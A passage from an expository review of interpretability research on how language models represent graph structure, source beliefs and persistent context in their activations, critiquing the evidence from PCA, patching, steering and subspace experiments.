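In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that could distinguish copying from learning the structure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a text made of 100-token segments, some from a walk on a grid and some from a walk on a ring. In one version, both graphs used the same 16 words. When grid and ring segments were equally common, the researchers found both graphs in the PCA plots and reported that the graphs occupied orthogonal subspaces. They argue that a copying circuit would have produced a single blend of the two.

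That argument needs more support. The team hadn't yet measured the angles between the subspaces and the graphs' own structure, and PCA would make any two sets of components orthogonal. Neighbour mixing might also produce both patterns, since each word would pick up information from its neighbours in both the grid and the ring. Applying Arditi's mixing step to the combined walk would show whether PCA then separates the two patterns. In the single-ring experiment, the team's normalised energy doesn't match the plots. It should fall as neighbouring words move closer together, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 while the ring supposedly became clearer.

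They also intervened on the model by pairing texts from the two graphs that ended in the same word, then replacing the whole final vector in one run with the vector from the other. This moved the model's preference 60% of the way to the other graph at layer 16 and 99% of the way at layer 30. In late layers, the patch also made the model favour neighbours that had never appeared next to the current word in the text being patched.

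Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this last result as evidence that the effect isn't just a replay of local transitions. But the text that supplied the vector was a 1,400-token walk on a graph with at most 24 connections, so it almost certainly contained the missing connections. A copying circuit could have retrieved them from that text, and the patch could then have carried over the result. The patch also replaced the whole vector, so it can't show that the graph is kept in a separate part of the vector.

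Steering gives better evidence. The team subtracted the average vector in ring texts from the average in grid texts and added five times the difference to the vectors in new ring texts. The model's preference moved 45% of the way towards the grid. Subtracting the same amount had the opposite effect, while random vectors of the same length and vectors made from shuffled labels did almost nothing. So some direction distinguishes the two kinds of text and affects the predictions. But the same vector was much less effective for connections that had not appeared in the text, which suggests that local copying still matters. The team concludes that the model uses both copying and a representation of the graph.

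### Parts that grow and shrink with the evidence

A part might also seem to vanish in a new context because it has shrunk to almost nothing. *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) predicts this for models trained on data from several sources. Each text comes from one source, such as a forum or an instruction manual, but the model isn't told which. It has to work out the source and keep track of what is going on within it.

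In their simplest example, coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 50%, and someone secretly picks one and keeps flipping it. Each coin starts with a weight of 0.5. The probability of three heads in a row is 0.512 for A and 0.125 for B, so after three heads the weight on A is 0.512/(0.512 + 0.125), or about 0.80.

Most sources also have hidden states of their own. If $b_k$ is the belief about the state of source $k$, assuming that this source produced the text, and $w_k$ is the weight on that source, the full belief is

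$$\eta = (w_1 b_1,\; w_2 b_2,\; \dots,\; w_K b_K), \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_K = 1$$

Suppose $b_1$ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The first component is (0.30, 0.15, 0.05) at a weight of 0.5, (0.54, 0.27, 0.09) at 0.9, and nearly zero at 0.01. This differs from the factored case, where topic and speaker are always both present, because here only one source can be right.

Ray and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from two versions of Mess3, the three-state process from the earlier experiments. Both versions used the same three tokens, so no single token revealed the source. On new sequences, a linear regression from the residual stream to the predicted beliefs had an R² of about 0.985 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network.

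The beliefs in this experiment vary in five dimensions, but the next-token probabilities vary in only two. The experiment therefore shows that the network represents more than its next prediction, which the earlier experiments with Mess3 did not show.

A network could also store the same information with the weights in one part and the beliefs at full size in others. Ray and colleagues mention this alternative but don't report how well it fits. They also report no interventions. A regression that fits well doesn't show that the components are at right angles. The predicted geometry was cleanest when the network's parameters were small at the start of training, so it may depend on how a network is trained.

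If large language models work this way, a part for legal procedure could be almost empty while the model reads a recipe. A researcher who fitted subspaces on recipes would miss that part, and one who tested a legal probe on recipes might think the model had rearranged its vectors. Measuring the length of the projection onto the part would help distinguish an empty part from one that encodes its information differently. But shrinking alone can't explain the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found, because it would bring the margin to zero but not below it.

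### Two preliminary experiments

Two experiments posted on a forum address related questions, but neither has the controls to support a firm conclusion. In *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, tailcalled (2024) asked whether each text uses its own subspace. The experiment pooled the vectors from every token and layer of a text and found the directions in which they were largest. It then restricted each layer's additions to the top directions and looked for the fewest directions with which the model still predicted the text as well as before. A short text about the meaning of life needed 1,886 directions out of a possible 4,096.

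The subspaces of four different texts overlapped about as much as random subspaces of the same sizes. tailcalled calls this "kind of a null result" and suggests superposition as one possible explanation. The experiment has no pairs of texts on the same topic, so we can't tell whether related texts overlap more. It also fits and scores each subspace on the same text. Pooling the layers could hide parts that exist only in some layers.

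The number of dimensions may partly reflect the length of the text. The text has roughly 70 tokens, so 32 layers provide only about 2,200 vectors, which can't span more than that many dimensions. A better comparison would use longer texts, with separate halves for fitting and testing.

The other forum experiment looked for information that persists from token to token in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. It measured how many tokens pass before a direction's value loses most of its correlation with its earlier value. For random directions, this usually took one token. A search for slower directions found 31 that accounted for about 80% of the persistence. Random mixtures of these 31 lasted a median of 25 tokens, compared with 1.5 for mixtures of the 31 highest-variance directions. The slower directions seemed to track the style, formatting and source of a web page.

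Shuffling the tokens within each document removed the persistence, so it depends on word order. But shuffling also breaks up runs of similar words, so the persistence could come from either a stored record of the context or similarity between neighbouring words. Shuffling whole sentences or paraphrasing them would be more informative. The method also subtracts each document's average, which removes anything that stays constant throughout, such as a single speaker.

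The experiment used one collection of web pages, so it doesn't show whether the same 31 directions are slow in conversations or computer code. It removed directions only from saved vectors and didn't measure the model's output, so it also doesn't show whether the model uses them. Removing the same number of high-variance directions eliminated the persistence just as thoroughly, so the slow directions don't seem to form a self-contained part.
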